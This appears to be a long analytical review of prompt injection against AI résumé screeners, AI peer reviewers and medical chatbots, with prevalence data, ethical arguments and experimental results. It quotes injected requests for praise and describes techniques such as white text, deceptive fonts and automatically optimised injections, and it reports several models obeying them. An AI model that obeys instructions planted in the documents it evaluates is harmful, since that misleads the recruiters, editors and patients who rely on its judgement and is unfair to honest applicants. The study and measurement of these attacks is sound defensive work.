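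A hidden order is wrong under both explanations, but a true skill in white text is wrong under only one. The applicant has concealed the skill from the recruiter, but being able to program in Java is a good reason to interview a programmer. An order in ordinary type at the end of a cover letter is also wrong under only one explanation, because anyone who opens the letter can read it, but it asks for a high rank without giving a reason. Neither explanation, in its simplest form, covers a false certificate in the education section, since it is visible and a certificate is the right kind of reason. The false certificate is wrong because it is a lie, whether or not an AI reads it.

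Concealment is hard to define because it depends on what the overseer normally reads. A recruiter who can reveal white text by selecting it could perhaps easily have become aware of it, but one who sees only a score would miss text of any colour. The encyclopedia also points out that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative without being hidden, so concealment cannot explain every case of manipulation.

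The idea of bypassing judgement can cover too little or too much. A recruiter who receives an inflated score still thinks before she decides, so her judgement hasn't been bypassed in the strictest sense. But if the idea covers every influence that isn't a reason, an applicant who dresses smartly counts as manipulative. The encyclopedia notes that one smart outfit is little evidence of what someone is like from day to day, but that it would be odd to call wearing it manipulation.

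The two explanations also differ on the ICML trap. The trap relied on concealment, because a reviewer who found the text could delete it. But it did not interfere with the judgement of reviewers who followed Policy A, because they never gave the paper to a model. The publicity also weakens the complaint about concealment, because reviewers could know that the conference used hidden instructions even if they could not see them.

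Concealment is the more practical basis for a rule, because software can compare what a page displays with the text extracted from it but cannot reliably tell whether a sentence offers a good reason. A rule that bans only hidden text would still permit the visible instruction in the cover letter, so an employer or journal that wants to exclude such instructions has to ban them separately.

### The self-defence argument

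Some authors who hide requests for praise in their papers say they are defending themselves against reviewers who break the rules. A Waseda University professor who co-wrote one such paper told Nikkei Asia (*'Positive review only'*, 2025) that the text was "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* reports that other proponents offer the same defence, apparently including the person whose social media post first suggested the trick.

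The fullest version is in the Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), an interview by the computer scientist Nil Mamano with an anonymous author. The author had earlier had a paper rejected and was fairly confident that a language model had written one of the reviews in its entirety. The reviewer did not respond to follow-up questions, and the editors did not assign a replacement. The author compares the hidden text to putting hot sauce in a packed lunch to catch a colleague who steals food, and says that "nothing happens if no one breaks the rules".

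The argument assumes that reviewers may not use AI, which was true at ICML in 2025 but isn't true everywhere. Lin cites a survey of 100 leading medical journals in which 46 per cent prohibited AI in peer review, 32 per cent allowed limited use and 22 per cent gave no guidance. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence began providing an AI-generated review of every paper alongside the human reviews. Hidden text in a paper submitted there could influence a system that the organisers had chosen to use.

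Even where a ban exists, the argument holds only if the text harms nobody except people who break the ban. But if the text works, it raises the paper's chances relative to other papers, whose authors have done nothing wrong. Mamano accepts that the prompts give an unfair advantage over other researchers, although he finds them more understandable as a response to an earlier wrong.

The next premise is that the reviewer's misconduct entitles the author to add hidden text. ICML rejected this in its 2025 statement by comparing the practice to bribery. Reviewers are not supposed to accept bribes, but an author who offers one is still guilty of misconduct. The comparison is imperfect because a bribed reviewer knows about the bribe, while a reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot may not know about the hidden text. That difference hardly helps the author, who has influenced the review without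 the reviewer's knowledge. A co-author at KAIST, a South Korean university, also accepted that the ban did not justify the text, telling Nikkei Asia that adding it had been inappropriate and that the paper would be withdrawn.

Finally, the argument's weakest assumption is that a request for praise is a suitable way to catch or deter such reviewers. Unlike hot sauce in a stolen lunch, a favourable review neither hurts the culprit nor identifies them, because it looks like any other favourable review. Lin argues that a real trap would use a neutral or obviously wrong instruction, such as one to review a different paper, and that the consistently self-serving wording is hard to square with a wish to detect AI use. He classes the hidden requests as a questionable research practice, a category that does not require proof of bad intent, partly because the near-identical wording suggests that many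 authors copied it from one another.

Mamano asked the author about using an instruction that wasn't self-serving. The author had not considered it at the time and would now prefer it, but worried that reviewers would notice an obvious trap and work around it. That worry justifies making a trap subtle, but not making one that favours the paper. Mamano points to hidden instructions that make a model add a covert marker, such as an invented citation, which a careless reviewer would not suspect. Lin suggests replacing certain letters with near-identical ones from another alphabet. Either method could expose AI use without improving the paper's chances.

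The complaint about careless AI reviews is still valid despite these objections, but it is a reason to ask the organisers for help or for a neutral trap. When the author tried using a hidden prompt, a conference rejected the paper for scientific misconduct, although its policies had not explicitly banned hidden prompts. The author had not consulted the co-authors beforehand. Under ICML's 2026 rules, their ignorance would not excuse them, and the conference could also reject every other paper the author had submitted.

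## Hidden text in job applications

### How many résumés contain it

Zhang and colleagues ran detection software over 196,682 résumés from hireEZ. Of these, 83,277 came from the company's candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025, and 113,405 came from employers' applicant tracking systems between July 2019 and December 2025. The software flagged 993 résumés in the first set (1.19 per cent) and 1,037 in the second (0.91 per cent), or 2,030 in all (about 1 per cent). The similar rates suggest the figure isn't peculiar to one pool of applicants, although both sets came from a single vendor.

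Very few of these résumés contained an instruction to the AI. In the first set, 90.5 per cent of the flagged résumés contained only planted claims, as did 95.7 per cent in the second, most often in a hidden list of skills. Roughly 140 résumés, or about one in 1,400, had a planted instruction. Around 60 per cent of the instructions combined several techniques, and 28 per cent were plain orders. None used the kind of odd phrase that a program finds by trial and error, as in Raina and colleagues' experiment.

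People who repeat the finding often blur this distinction. Kingery reports that at least 1 per cent of the résumés contained hidden instructions. *AI Prompt Injections*, a note for employers from the American law firm Mintz, separates claims from instructions. However, it describes the claims as fabricated skills, fictitious work history and phantom credentials, although Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the claims were true.

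### Whether 1 per cent is a minimum

Zhang and colleagues call their figure a conservative lower bound because the software must have missed some hidden text. But the software also wrongly flagged some résumés, and those errors raise the figure.

To estimate the main detector's errors, the researchers ran a second detector on 62,029 résumés from the first set. Both detectors flagged 517. The researchers checked 100 of these by hand and judged every one to be a deliberate attempt at manipulation. The main detector alone flagged another 276, and they judged 60 of the 100 they checked to be deliberate. These results imply that about 683 of the main detector's 793 flags were right, a precision of 86.1 per cent. If the same precision holds for all 2,030 flagged résumés, about 1,750 contained planted text, which is 0.9 per cent of the total.

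The researchers also checked 100 résumés that neither detector had flagged and found no hidden text, but the sample was too small to rule out missed cases. If 3 per cent of the unflagged résumés contained hidden text, a random sample of 100 would still include none of them about one time in 20. The true share across the whole collection could therefore be from 0.9 per cent to nearly 4 per cent.

For 1 per cent to be a minimum, the main detector must have missed at least as many real cases as it wrongly flagged résumés. It wrongly flagged about 110 of the 62,029 résumés. The second detector found 41 real cases that the main one had missed, so about 70 more would have to be among the 61,151 résumés that neither detector flagged. That is roughly one in 900, and a sample of 100 is far too small to show whether they exist. A minimum of 1 per cent is plausible, but 0.9 per cent is safer.

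The detectors also looked only for text that a person would have trouble seeing, so the count leaves out applicants who address the AI in ordinary black type at the end of a résumé.

### A falling share and a rising count

In the applicant tracking data, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent from late 2019 to the end of 2023. It rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024 and fell back to 0.67 per cent by the second half of 2025. The share in the matching product also fell, from about 1.5 per cent in mid-2024 to about 1.0 per cent in late 2025.

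The paper's abstract mentions only an increase over the past one to two years. The body reports the fall, but adds that the number of flagged résumés kept growing. Zhang and colleagues estimated that number for the matching product by multiplying each month's share by the number of résumés the product received. According to Kingery, the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025.

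For the count to rise sevenfold while the share fell by a third, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold. The sevenfold rise therefore mostly reflects hireEZ's growing volume. It matters to the people who handle the flagged files, but it isn't evidence that applicants became more likely to hide text. Mintz nevertheless tells employers that the 1 per cent figure is growing, and *ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on defences, repeats the abstract's claim that prevalence rose.

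Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise in 2024, and that applicants later became more cautious as employers learned to look for it. They tested neither explanation. A change in the mix of employers supplying the résumés could produce a similar pattern.

The trend in planted instructions may differ from the trend in hidden text as a whole. Planted instructions appeared in about 0.11 per cent of résumés in the newer set and 0.04 per cent in the older, longer one. The higher rate could be early growth or just a result of differences between the two sets.

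Hidden text appeared in résumés from applicants with different levels of education and seniority and in different fields. In the newer set, the software flagged 1.26 per cent of people with a master's degree and 1.07 per cent of those with a bachelor's. Entry-level and executive candidates had above-average rates in both sets, and managers had the lowest. Technology workers produced the most flagged résumés because so many of the applicants worked in technology, but their rate was close to average.

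### Other estimates, from 1 to 41 per cent

Two recruitment companies have reported how often they find such tricks. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a syndicated *New York Times* report, says that the hiring platform Greenhouse found them in 1 per cent of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025. The staffing firm ManpowerGroup detects hidden text in around 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10 per cent of those it scans with AI. Dodds (2025), in *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?*, adds that the 10 per cent figure applies to résumés scanned with the firm's new AI system, and that the share of all its résumés is probably in single digits.

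Neither news report gives an error rate for ManpowerGroup's detector. Two in five of the résumés that only hireEZ's main detector flagged were false alarms, so a company that counts all invisible text could easily report a higher figure than one that checks each case. ManpowerGroup may also attract different applicants.

Fortune (2025) reports a far higher figure from a Greenhouse survey, in which 41 per cent of American job seekers admitted using hidden text to get past AI filters. Some difference is possible because the survey counts people, while the other figures count résumés. But if all job seekers sent the same number of applications, 41 per cent of them would produce a 1 per cent rate only if each hid text in about one application in 40. Someone who adds hidden text to a standard résumé would send it much more often than that. Some respondents probably understood the question more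 broadly, perhaps as covering any use of keywords to suit the software.

Someone other than the applicant may have added the hidden text. Max Leaming, ManpowerGroup's head of data science, tells Dodds that recruiters or résumé-sending services could be doing it, since recruiters earn money from successful applications.

### What applicants and recruiters report

These figures count attempts, so they can't show whether hidden text gets anyone an interview. Some applicants believe it does. The Star describes a recent graduate who applied for about 60 psychology jobs with her normal résumé and got one interview. After adding hidden instructions, she applied for about 30 more and got six interviews.

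If the two batches had the same chance of success, a result this lopsided would occur only about once in 200 times. But she sent the second batch later, possibly to different kinds of employer, and people who try the trick and fail have less reason to tell a reporter. With so many people trying it, some will happen to do better after they start using it.

Recruiters and vendors tend to doubt that hidden text works. Leaming says the odds of success were reasonable two years earlier but are now "incredibly slim", and the recruiting consultant Mike Peditto tells Dodds that he can't think of a legitimate tracking system the trick would fool. Neither offers test results, and Leaming's job is to catch such text. The Star reports that some instructions still get past ManpowerGroup's software and are found only later.

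Applicants can be rejected when recruiters find hidden text. Natalie Park, a recruiter at the software company Commercetools, finds it almost every week and rejects the candidates who used it. Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, received five interview invitations within days of adding an instruction to his résumé, but at least one recruiter rejected him after finding it. People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* describes an application for a legal and compliance job that contained about 1,500 characters of white text. The chief executive who found the text questioned its use for a role that depends on integrity.

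### One planted sentence among ten equal candidates

An experiment can separate the effect of the hidden text from luck and timing. Baxi and colleagues based their ranking test on a real advertisement for an IT support specialist in New York that asked for at least five years' experience. In the simplest version, all ten synthetic candidates had exactly five years, and the model had to rank them without ties.

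When DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked the résumés, adding the sentence of praise to one of them moved it up 4.16 places on average, from 5.5 (the middle of the list) to about 1.3. This was 92 per cent of the largest possible gain, 4.5 places.

If the employer interviews the top three of ten equal candidates, each would normally have a 30 per cent chance of an interview. The candidate with the planted sentence would have at least an 88 per cent chance, because a résumé with an average place of 1.3 can rarely fall below third.

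With GPT-4o-mini, the planted instruction moved the résumé only to about position 3.1 and improved its rank in 59.7 per cent of rounds. The sentence of praise reportedly raised the résumé by an average of 0.64 places but improved its rank in only 7.4 per cent of rounds. These two results are hard to reconcile, because each improvement would have to average at least 8.6 places, almost the whole distance from last to first. One of the numbers may be wrong, though both suggest a small effect.

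These tests favour the applicant who plants text, because the model has little else to separate the candidates. Moving to the top of such a list denies the other nine candidates a fair chance, even though none of them was better.

### When several applicants plant text

Baxi and colleagues also added the same text to several résumés at once. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the gain shrank steadily as more résumés contained the text, and the success rate approached zero once about eight of the ten did. With GPT-4o-mini, the instruction showed the same decline, while the sentence of praise had little effect regardless of how many résumés contained it.

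Part of the reason is that only one candidate can be first, and a candidate can move up only if another moves down. The table shows what would happen with ten equal candidates if the model always ranked résumés with planted text above those without it.

| Résumés with planted text | Average gain for each (places) | Average loss for each of the others (places) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
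| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0 | none left |

When all ten applicants plant text, each one's average place is the same as when none do. Baxi and colleagues conclude that competition removes the value of planting. But they measure each gain against a round in which nobody plants text, whereas an applicant has to respond to what her rivals are doing. In the table's extreme case, if nine rivals plant text and she doesn't, she comes last. If she joins them, her average place is 5.5. Planting is still worth 4.5 places to her, as much as if she were the only one doing it. Everyone would then have a reason to plant text, even though nobody is better off when all of them do.

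The models probably did not always put the résumés with planted text first. If DeepSeek-V3.2 had done so, more than half of those résumés should still have moved up when eight of the ten contained planted text, but the success rate was close to zero. The model may have given the sentence less weight once most résumés contained it, in which case an honest applicant would lose less by leaving it out. Baxi and colleagues did not analyse what happened to the résumés without planted text. Those résumés could lose much more than the others gain. If eight résumés with planted text rise by an average of a quarter of a place, the other two fall by an average of one place.

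At present, most applicants who hide text have few rivals doing the same. If 1 per cent of applicants hide text independently of one another, about 10 per cent of ten-person pools will include at least one of them, and 96 per cent of those pools will include only one. Even a pool of 200 would include only about two. Real hiring is therefore close to the conditions in which Baxi and colleagues found the largest gains.

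### Weaker candidates above stronger ones

When Baxi and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with a planted instruction on a pool that mixed candidates with five and ten years' experience, a weaker candidate outranked a stronger one nearly every time. Their paper, however, says that planted text can "occasionally" allow this.

If the model normally ranked the five weaker candidates below the five stronger ones, their average gain of 6.5 places moved them from an average of 8th place to 1.5. To average 1.5, they must have reached the top five in at least about nine rounds in ten. Whenever a weaker candidate is in the top five, at least one stronger candidate must be below her, so in those rounds the instruction put a less experienced candidate above a more experienced one.

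"Occasionally" also understates the effect of the sentence of praise with DeepSeek-V3.2. By a similar calculation, it lifted a weaker candidate into the top five in more than a quarter of rounds. The word describes the GPT-4o-mini results better. On average, the sentence of praise barely changed weaker candidates' rank with that model, and the instruction raised them by 2.6 places. The instruction improved their rank in 45.6 per cent of rounds.

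The "weaker" candidates in this experiment were only less experienced. All of them met the advertisement's minimum of five years, and years of experience are a crude measure of how well someone would do the job. The result shows that planted text can outweigh a difference in experience that would otherwise have affected the model's recommendation, but not that it would get an unqualified person hired.

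### Other models and other kinds of text

Baxi and colleagues studied one job and two models, one of which, GPT-4o-mini, is now old. They also gave the models plain text, so the experiment skipped the stage where a commercial system might remove hidden text or fail to copy it into any field.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) planted instructions in synthetic résumés for 14 jobs and tested them on four newer models that anyone can download. Without protection, MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra often followed the instructions. Marking the résumé as outside material greatly reduced this for the first two, but Nemotron-3-Ultra continued to comply. GPT-OSS-120B followed none of the instructions once the prompt included a simple warning. The paper's introduction reports a fall in compliance from about 96 per cent to below 6 per cent, but that can't describe all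 four models.

Roy and colleagues also show that screening can be unreliable without planted text. When asked to pick the better of two résumés, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose the stronger one less than half the time if it came first. MiniMax-M3 recommended shortlisting a software engineer in every run even after the researchers removed three required qualifications, so there was no rejection for planted text to reverse.

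*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* used 1,000 real LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job advertisements in 14 fields. The researchers paired each person with up to five suitable jobs and asked models to classify the match as none, potential or strong. The most effective types of planted text succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, but a success could be a move from no match to a potential match, which might not lead to an interview.

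Most hidden text in real résumés consists of keywords, and their effect differs sharply between models. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared two versions of a résumé for a finance job from someone with no relevant experience, one plain and one stuffed with finance terms. Grok-fast scored the plain version 15 out of 100 on average and the stuffed version 92. ChatGPT-fast and Gemini-fast showed no effect, and ChatGPT-fast described the stuffed résumé as satirical or incoherent. Applicants who hide keywords usually can't tell which kind of model will process their résumé.

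None of these experiments included a recruiter, so none measured interviews or job offers. Julia Toothacre, a career strategist quoted by Dodds, says many recruiters rely more on knockout questions, where certain answers disqualify an applicant whatever their résumé contains. Nathalia Aryani, a human resources director quoted by People Matters, says recruiters often review applications in batches and stop once they have enough suitable candidates. A higher AI ranking may make no difference if they review applications in the order they arrived, but a gain of four places could decide whether anyone opens the file if they start at the top of the AI's list.

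## Hidden instructions in papers sent for peer review

Peer reviewers are supposed to read every paper they agree to review, whereas a recruiter may never open a résumé that an AI system ranks low. Hidden text can affect a review only if the reviewer gives the paper to an AI system. Many conferences and journals forbid this, but some authors evidently expected reviewers to do it anyway.

Nikkei Asia found hidden requests for praise in 17 arXiv preprints, which are papers posted publicly before formal review. Their lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Peking University, the National University of Singapore, the University of Washington, Columbia, Waseda and KAIST. The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* dates the report to 1 July 2025 and describes one paper with white text addressed to AI reviewers directly below the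 abstract.

Lin searched for similar wording on 7 July and found 18 papers. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three contained instructions to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained a longer outline of the strengths to praise and the trivial weaknesses to mention. He found no examples in four other preprint archives or among published papers on Google Scholar.

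Lin also lists which version of each paper contained the text. Eleven were first versions, and their arXiv numbers date the earliest to January 2025, so authors were doing this at least five months before the newspaper noticed. The other seven were revised versions, which don't show when the text was added.

Known cases are concentrated on arXiv partly because people can inspect the files there. The Blog of the APA explains that arXiv encourages authors to upload their source files, the typesetting code behind a paper, and lets anyone download them. Commands that turn text white are easy to see in those files. Conferences receive only PDFs, and many never publish the papers they reject. An author could plant text in the conference copy and remove it from the public one, so Lin treats 18 as a lower bound, not an estimate of how common the practice is. Hidden text in a preprint may also have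 been absent from the version reviewers received.

### How universities and conferences responded

KAIST's press office told Nikkei Asia that the university had not known about the hidden text, did not tolerate it, and would use the case to set guidelines on AI. ICML, in a 2025 statement quoted by Willison, treated hidden requests for praise as misconduct. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine-learning meeting, took the same position in its rules for 2026. Many other conferences and publishers had no explicit rule for authors in 2025. Publishers' rules for reviewers varied. Lin reports that Elsevier and Cell Press banned AI in peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it.

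Li and colleagues cite a *Nature* survey in which more than half of researchers said they used AI tools when reviewing, often against the rules. At ICML in 2026, the organisers used hidden text of their own to catch 506 reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to. Agarwal and colleagues found that 51 of them had used it in more than half of their reviews. A request for praise planted in a paper could therefore have influenced some AI-written reviews.

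### Six experiments with very different results

*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested ten models as reviewers of 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. After Keuper added a sentence that called the paper really good and asked for high scores, GPT-5-mini rated 100 per cent of the papers at least a borderline accept, up from 54 per cent.

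Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, used the same model to review 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. They added a hidden instruction, common in the 2025 preprints, to give a positive review and leave out the negatives. The average rating rose by only 0.35 points, from 6.86 to 7.21 out of 10.

Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) found that the request had even less effect in *Publish to Perish*. They submitted two rejected ICLR papers to GPT-4o five times each, with and without the hidden text. One paper's average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7, and the other's stayed at 8. Lin cites a larger rise, from 5.34 to 7.99, reported by Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) in *Are We There Yet?*.

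Li and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, some of them recent, on 898 papers. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested four automated review systems on 50 rejected papers, most of them submitted to ICLR 2025.

The table compares the studies that report scores before and after the hidden instructions were added. The last column shows each rise as a percentage of the largest rise the scale allowed, so 100 per cent means the score reached the top of the scale.

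| Study | Reviewing model or system | Task | Measure | Without planted text | With planted text | Share of possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keuper | GPT-5-mini | Fill in ICLR's review form, knowing that under 25% of papers get in | Papers rated 6 or more | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Keuper | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same | Same | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Keuper | Ministral 8B | Same | Same | 89% | 90% | 9% |
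| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Review critically, with a sample paper for each score | Mean rating, 1–10 | 6.86 | 7.21 | 11% |
| Collu and colleagues, first paper | GPT-4o | Give strengths, weaknesses and a rating | Mean rating, 1–10 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 24% |
| Collu and colleagues, second paper | GPT-4o | Same | Same | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0% |
| Ye, Pang and colleagues | Automated review system | Write a review | Rating estimated from the review, 1–10 | 5.34 | 7.99 | 57% |
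| Teo and colleagues | LLM-Review (a GPT model) | Write a review without a score | Rating estimated from the review, 1–10 | 6.88 | 9.30 | 78% |
| Teo and colleagues | AI Reviewer (o4-mini) | Write several reviews and merge them | System's own rating, 1–10 | 6.68 | 8.00 | 40% |
| Teo and colleagues | AgentReview (a GPT model) | Simulate reviewers, authors and chairs | System's own rating, 1–10 | 5.68 | 6.11 | 10% |
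| Teo and colleagues | MLR (Claude Sonnet 4) | Read the paper in three passes, then review it | System's own rating, 1–10 | 6.44 | 6.70 | 7% |

### How much the ceiling explains

The effect differed among the models Keuper tested mostly because acceptance cannot exceed 100 per cent. The same sentence raised acceptance by 46 percentage points with GPT-5-mini and only six with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both ended up accepting every paper. Without the sentence, six of the ten models already rated at least 85 per cent of the papers positively, while human reviewers did so for 43 per cent. Keuper's abstract gives this share as above 95 per cent "in many models", but only two of the ten reached that level.

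Keuper also planted a sentence that called the paper really bad and asked for low scores. Mistral Medium accepted 99 per cent of papers with no planted text, 100 per cent with the praise and none with the criticism. A test that used only praise would have made this model look almost immune to planted text, because its acceptance rate could barely rise. Four other models' acceptance rates also fell to zero with the criticism.

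Ratings from DeepSeek R1 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B barely moved in either direction. More than half of their ratings were numbers that ICLR's form doesn't allow, such as 4, so these models were failing at the basic task. Keuper suggests that models which follow instructions precisely may be easier to manipulate, and points out that a lazy reviewer would have little use for models that don't.

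The rating ceiling cannot explain the small effect Zhu and colleagues found with GPT-5-mini. The average rating started at 6.86, which left more than three points to gain. The model never gave a 10 unless specifically told to, so 8 may have been the highest rating it would normally give. Even then, the planted text achieved less than a third of the possible rise from 6.86 to 8. The ratings of Collu and colleagues' two papers had less room to rise, but the planted text also told GPT-4o to mention no negatives. A rating ceiling would not prevent the model from following that instruction, yet GPT-4o still listed weaknesses every time.

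High baseline ratings limit the number of flips. Zhu and colleagues set a cutoff of 5 because at least 95 per cent of the papers ICLR accepted as posters, its lowest acceptance tier, had average human ratings above that. Without any planted text, GPT-5-mini rated 479 of 500 rejected papers 5 or higher, leaving 21 to flip. This cutoff is lenient for a single AI rating, because a 5 on ICLR's scale means a borderline reject. About 18 per cent of all the ICLR papers in the sample would have fallen below a cutoff of 6.

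### What the planted text asked for

Asking for a particular result worked much better than asking for general praise. When Zhu and colleagues planted a demand for a perfect score, GPT-5-mini gave a 10 in 30 per cent of cases. If those papers were typical and the other papers' scores did not change, the average score would rise by about 0.9 points, nearly three times the effect of the general request. A demand to list only one weakness also worked 30 per cent of the time. The older GPT-4o-mini was easier to manipulate, giving the perfect score in 57 per cent of cases and listing a single weakness in up to 81 per cent.

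Keuper asked for high scores in the planted sentence, whereas Zhu and colleagues made a general request that didn't mention a score. Keuper also put the sentence directly into the user's message ahead of the paper, where a model is likely to give it more authority, while Zhu and colleagues hid theirs inside the PDF. Both differences may have contributed to the gap between their results, but the two experiments also used different papers and review prompts, so they cannot show how much each difference mattered.

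Repeating the request did not help. Zhu and colleagues planted it three, five, seven or nine times, and the average rating stayed between 7.25 and 7.29. When the request was on the first page, 62.7 per cent of papers received an 8, compared with 59.2 per cent when it was in the middle, a difference of about 50 papers. Zhu and colleagues say this fits earlier evidence that models pay more attention to the beginning and end of a long document than to the middle, but the gap is small.

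Collu and colleagues had more success with their own hidden text, which included markers meant to catch the model's attention. They tested it on 26 rejected ICLR papers. It generally worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 the result depended heavily on whether the markers suited the model. Hidden prompts that others had proposed had no effect or did worse. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) describes a program that repeatedly rewrites the planted text based on scores from a stand-in AI reviewer, and finds that this raises scores more reliably than fixed wording. The weak results for the 2025 preprints therefore apply to a phrase that authors copied from one another, and a more skilled author could do better.

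### What the reviewer asked for

The reviewer's prompt can affect scores more than the planted text. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the same ICLR papers, without planted text, under three sets of instructions. With no reference papers, it gave 66 per cent of them an 8. When they told it to act as the most critical reviewer on the committee, it gave 7 per cent an 8 and 73 per cent a 6. The published percentages imply average scores of about 7.3 and 5.8, a difference roughly four times the effect of the hidden request for praise.

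Asking the model to be critical might also weaken the effect of planted text, but there is little evidence for this. Lin says that hidden text did not change the output in his test when he explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. He links to a conversation with Gemini, and Keuper found that Gemini's web service did not pick up white or tiny text from a PDF, though ChatGPT did. If that was also true in Lin's test, the model may never have received the hidden text. But Collu and colleagues influenced a Gemini model with planted text, so it is uncertain whether the prompt or the unread text explains Lin's result.

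### Where the rise from 5.34 to 7.99 comes from

Lin presents these figures, including the 7.99, as review scores, but they are estimates from a second model. Ye, Pang and colleagues had the reviewing system write reviews of ICLR 2024 papers, then trained the second model on real reviews to estimate the rating that would go with each text. The starting figure is 5.34 in their introduction and 5.37 in their results section, a difference too small to matter.

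This method probably lowered the baseline. Ye, Pang and colleagues noticed that the AI reviews listed strengths and weaknesses in much the same tone whatever the paper's quality, and their rating model rated such balanced reviews as borderline. The other studies show that a model tends to give higher scores when it chooses them itself. The experiment therefore left room for a large rise that a test of GPT-4o's own ratings would not have allowed.

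The planted text was also much more elaborate than the usual one-line request. It appeared after the conclusion in tiny white type and supplied the content of a favourable review, including strengths to emphasise and weaknesses to play down. The resulting reviews contained 92 per cent of the planted points, compared with 3 per cent without the text. The share of the AI's points that human reviewers had also made fell from 53 to 16 per cent. These results don't depend on the estimated ratings, and they are strong evidence that planted text can control what a review says.

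Teo and colleagues used a similar planted text and measured scores for three of their systems in two ways, using each system's own rating and a rating that GPT-4.1 estimated from the written review. AI Reviewer's own rating rose more than AgentReview's, by 1.32 points against 0.43, but its estimated rating rose less, by 0.72 against 1.68. AgentReview nearly always gives scores between 4 and 6, well below the top of the official scale, so its own rating could hardly rise even when its review became much more favourable.

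### What the 2026 tests add

The smallest change in Teo and colleagues' test was in their own system, MLR, whose ratings rose by an average of 0.26 points. Individual ratings moved much further in both directions, with a standard deviation of 1.85. MLR detected the planted text in 8 of the 50 cases and treated most of these as serious ethical violations. If each of those eight papers lost four points, for example, the other 42 must have gained an average of about 1.1 points. An author who tried this would probably get a higher rating but would risk a disastrous review.

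The systems in that test ran on models from 2025 or earlier. Li and colleagues included newer ones, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used a font that shows people harmless words while the file stores an instruction to give only a positive review. To reduce the ceiling problem, they counted effects only for papers that a model had rated below 8 without the instruction. They report that the instruction raised a substantial fraction of these papers to 8 or more, and that the effect differed sharply between model families.

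The baselines also suggest that score ceilings may matter less in future. Llama 3.3 70B rated ICLR 2025 papers 1.81 points higher than human reviewers did, but GPT-5.4 rated them 0.54 points lower. A stricter model is a better reviewer in one respect, but it also leaves more papers below the acceptance line, where planted text can change the outcome. GPT-5.4's lower ratings don't show whether it is harder to manipulate.

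### No evidence from a real decision

No study shows that a planted instruction changed whether a conference or journal accepted a paper. All of these experiments generated reviews of old papers outside the review process, so no human reviewer edited the text and no committee weighed it against other reviews. ICLR papers usually get three or four initial reviews. If planted text raised one of four ratings by two points, the average would rise by half a point, and the chair could still disregard that review.

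Ye, Pang and colleagues simulated the effect on a whole conference by replacing 5 per cent of ICLR's human reviews with manipulated AI reviews. Of the papers ranked in the top 30 per cent, 12 per cent dropped out of that group. Ordinary AI reviews changed the ranking too, though less, so the planted text caused only part of the change. The researchers also assumed that reviewers submit the AI's text unaltered.

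Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis of ICLR which found that AI-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers and increased the chance of acceptance by 3.1 per cent. That analysis was about AI assistance in general, not planted text. ICML's 2026 trap shows that hidden instructions can pass from a paper into a submitted review, but the organisers' text asked for two odd phrases rather than a better score.

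ICML had already accepted at least one of the preprints in the Nikkei report when a co-author promised to withdraw it. Nobody has shown that its reviewers used AI, or that they would have rejected it without the hidden text. Even a full record of the reviews might not show whether the text affected the decision, because peer review is so inconsistent. Zhu and colleagues describe an experiment at NeurIPS in which a second committee would have rejected about 57 per cent of the papers that the first one accepted.

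## Planted text and medical advice

None of the medical studies discussed here reports a case in which planted text changed a real patient's care. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that someone could embed instructions in clinical notes that a hospital imports from elsewhere and an AI documentation system later processes. The evidence they cite comes from experiments.

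The motive is also less obvious than in hiring or peer review, because patients rarely gain from a wrong diagnosis. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, suggest that the attackers could be cybercriminals, blackmailers, malicious insiders or political actors. A company selling supplements or a patient seeking opioids would have a more ordinary motive.

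Researchers have tested hidden text in patients' chat messages, instructions written on scans, and false statements in medical notes. A success rate from one of these settings is weak evidence of the rate in another.

### Altered messages in a patient's chat

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues ran 216 simulated conversations between a patient and one of three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They wrote 12 medical situations and ran each one three times per model with hidden text and three times without. The patient asked for treatment in the third of six turns. In the attacked conversations, a program added the hidden text to that request before the model received it.

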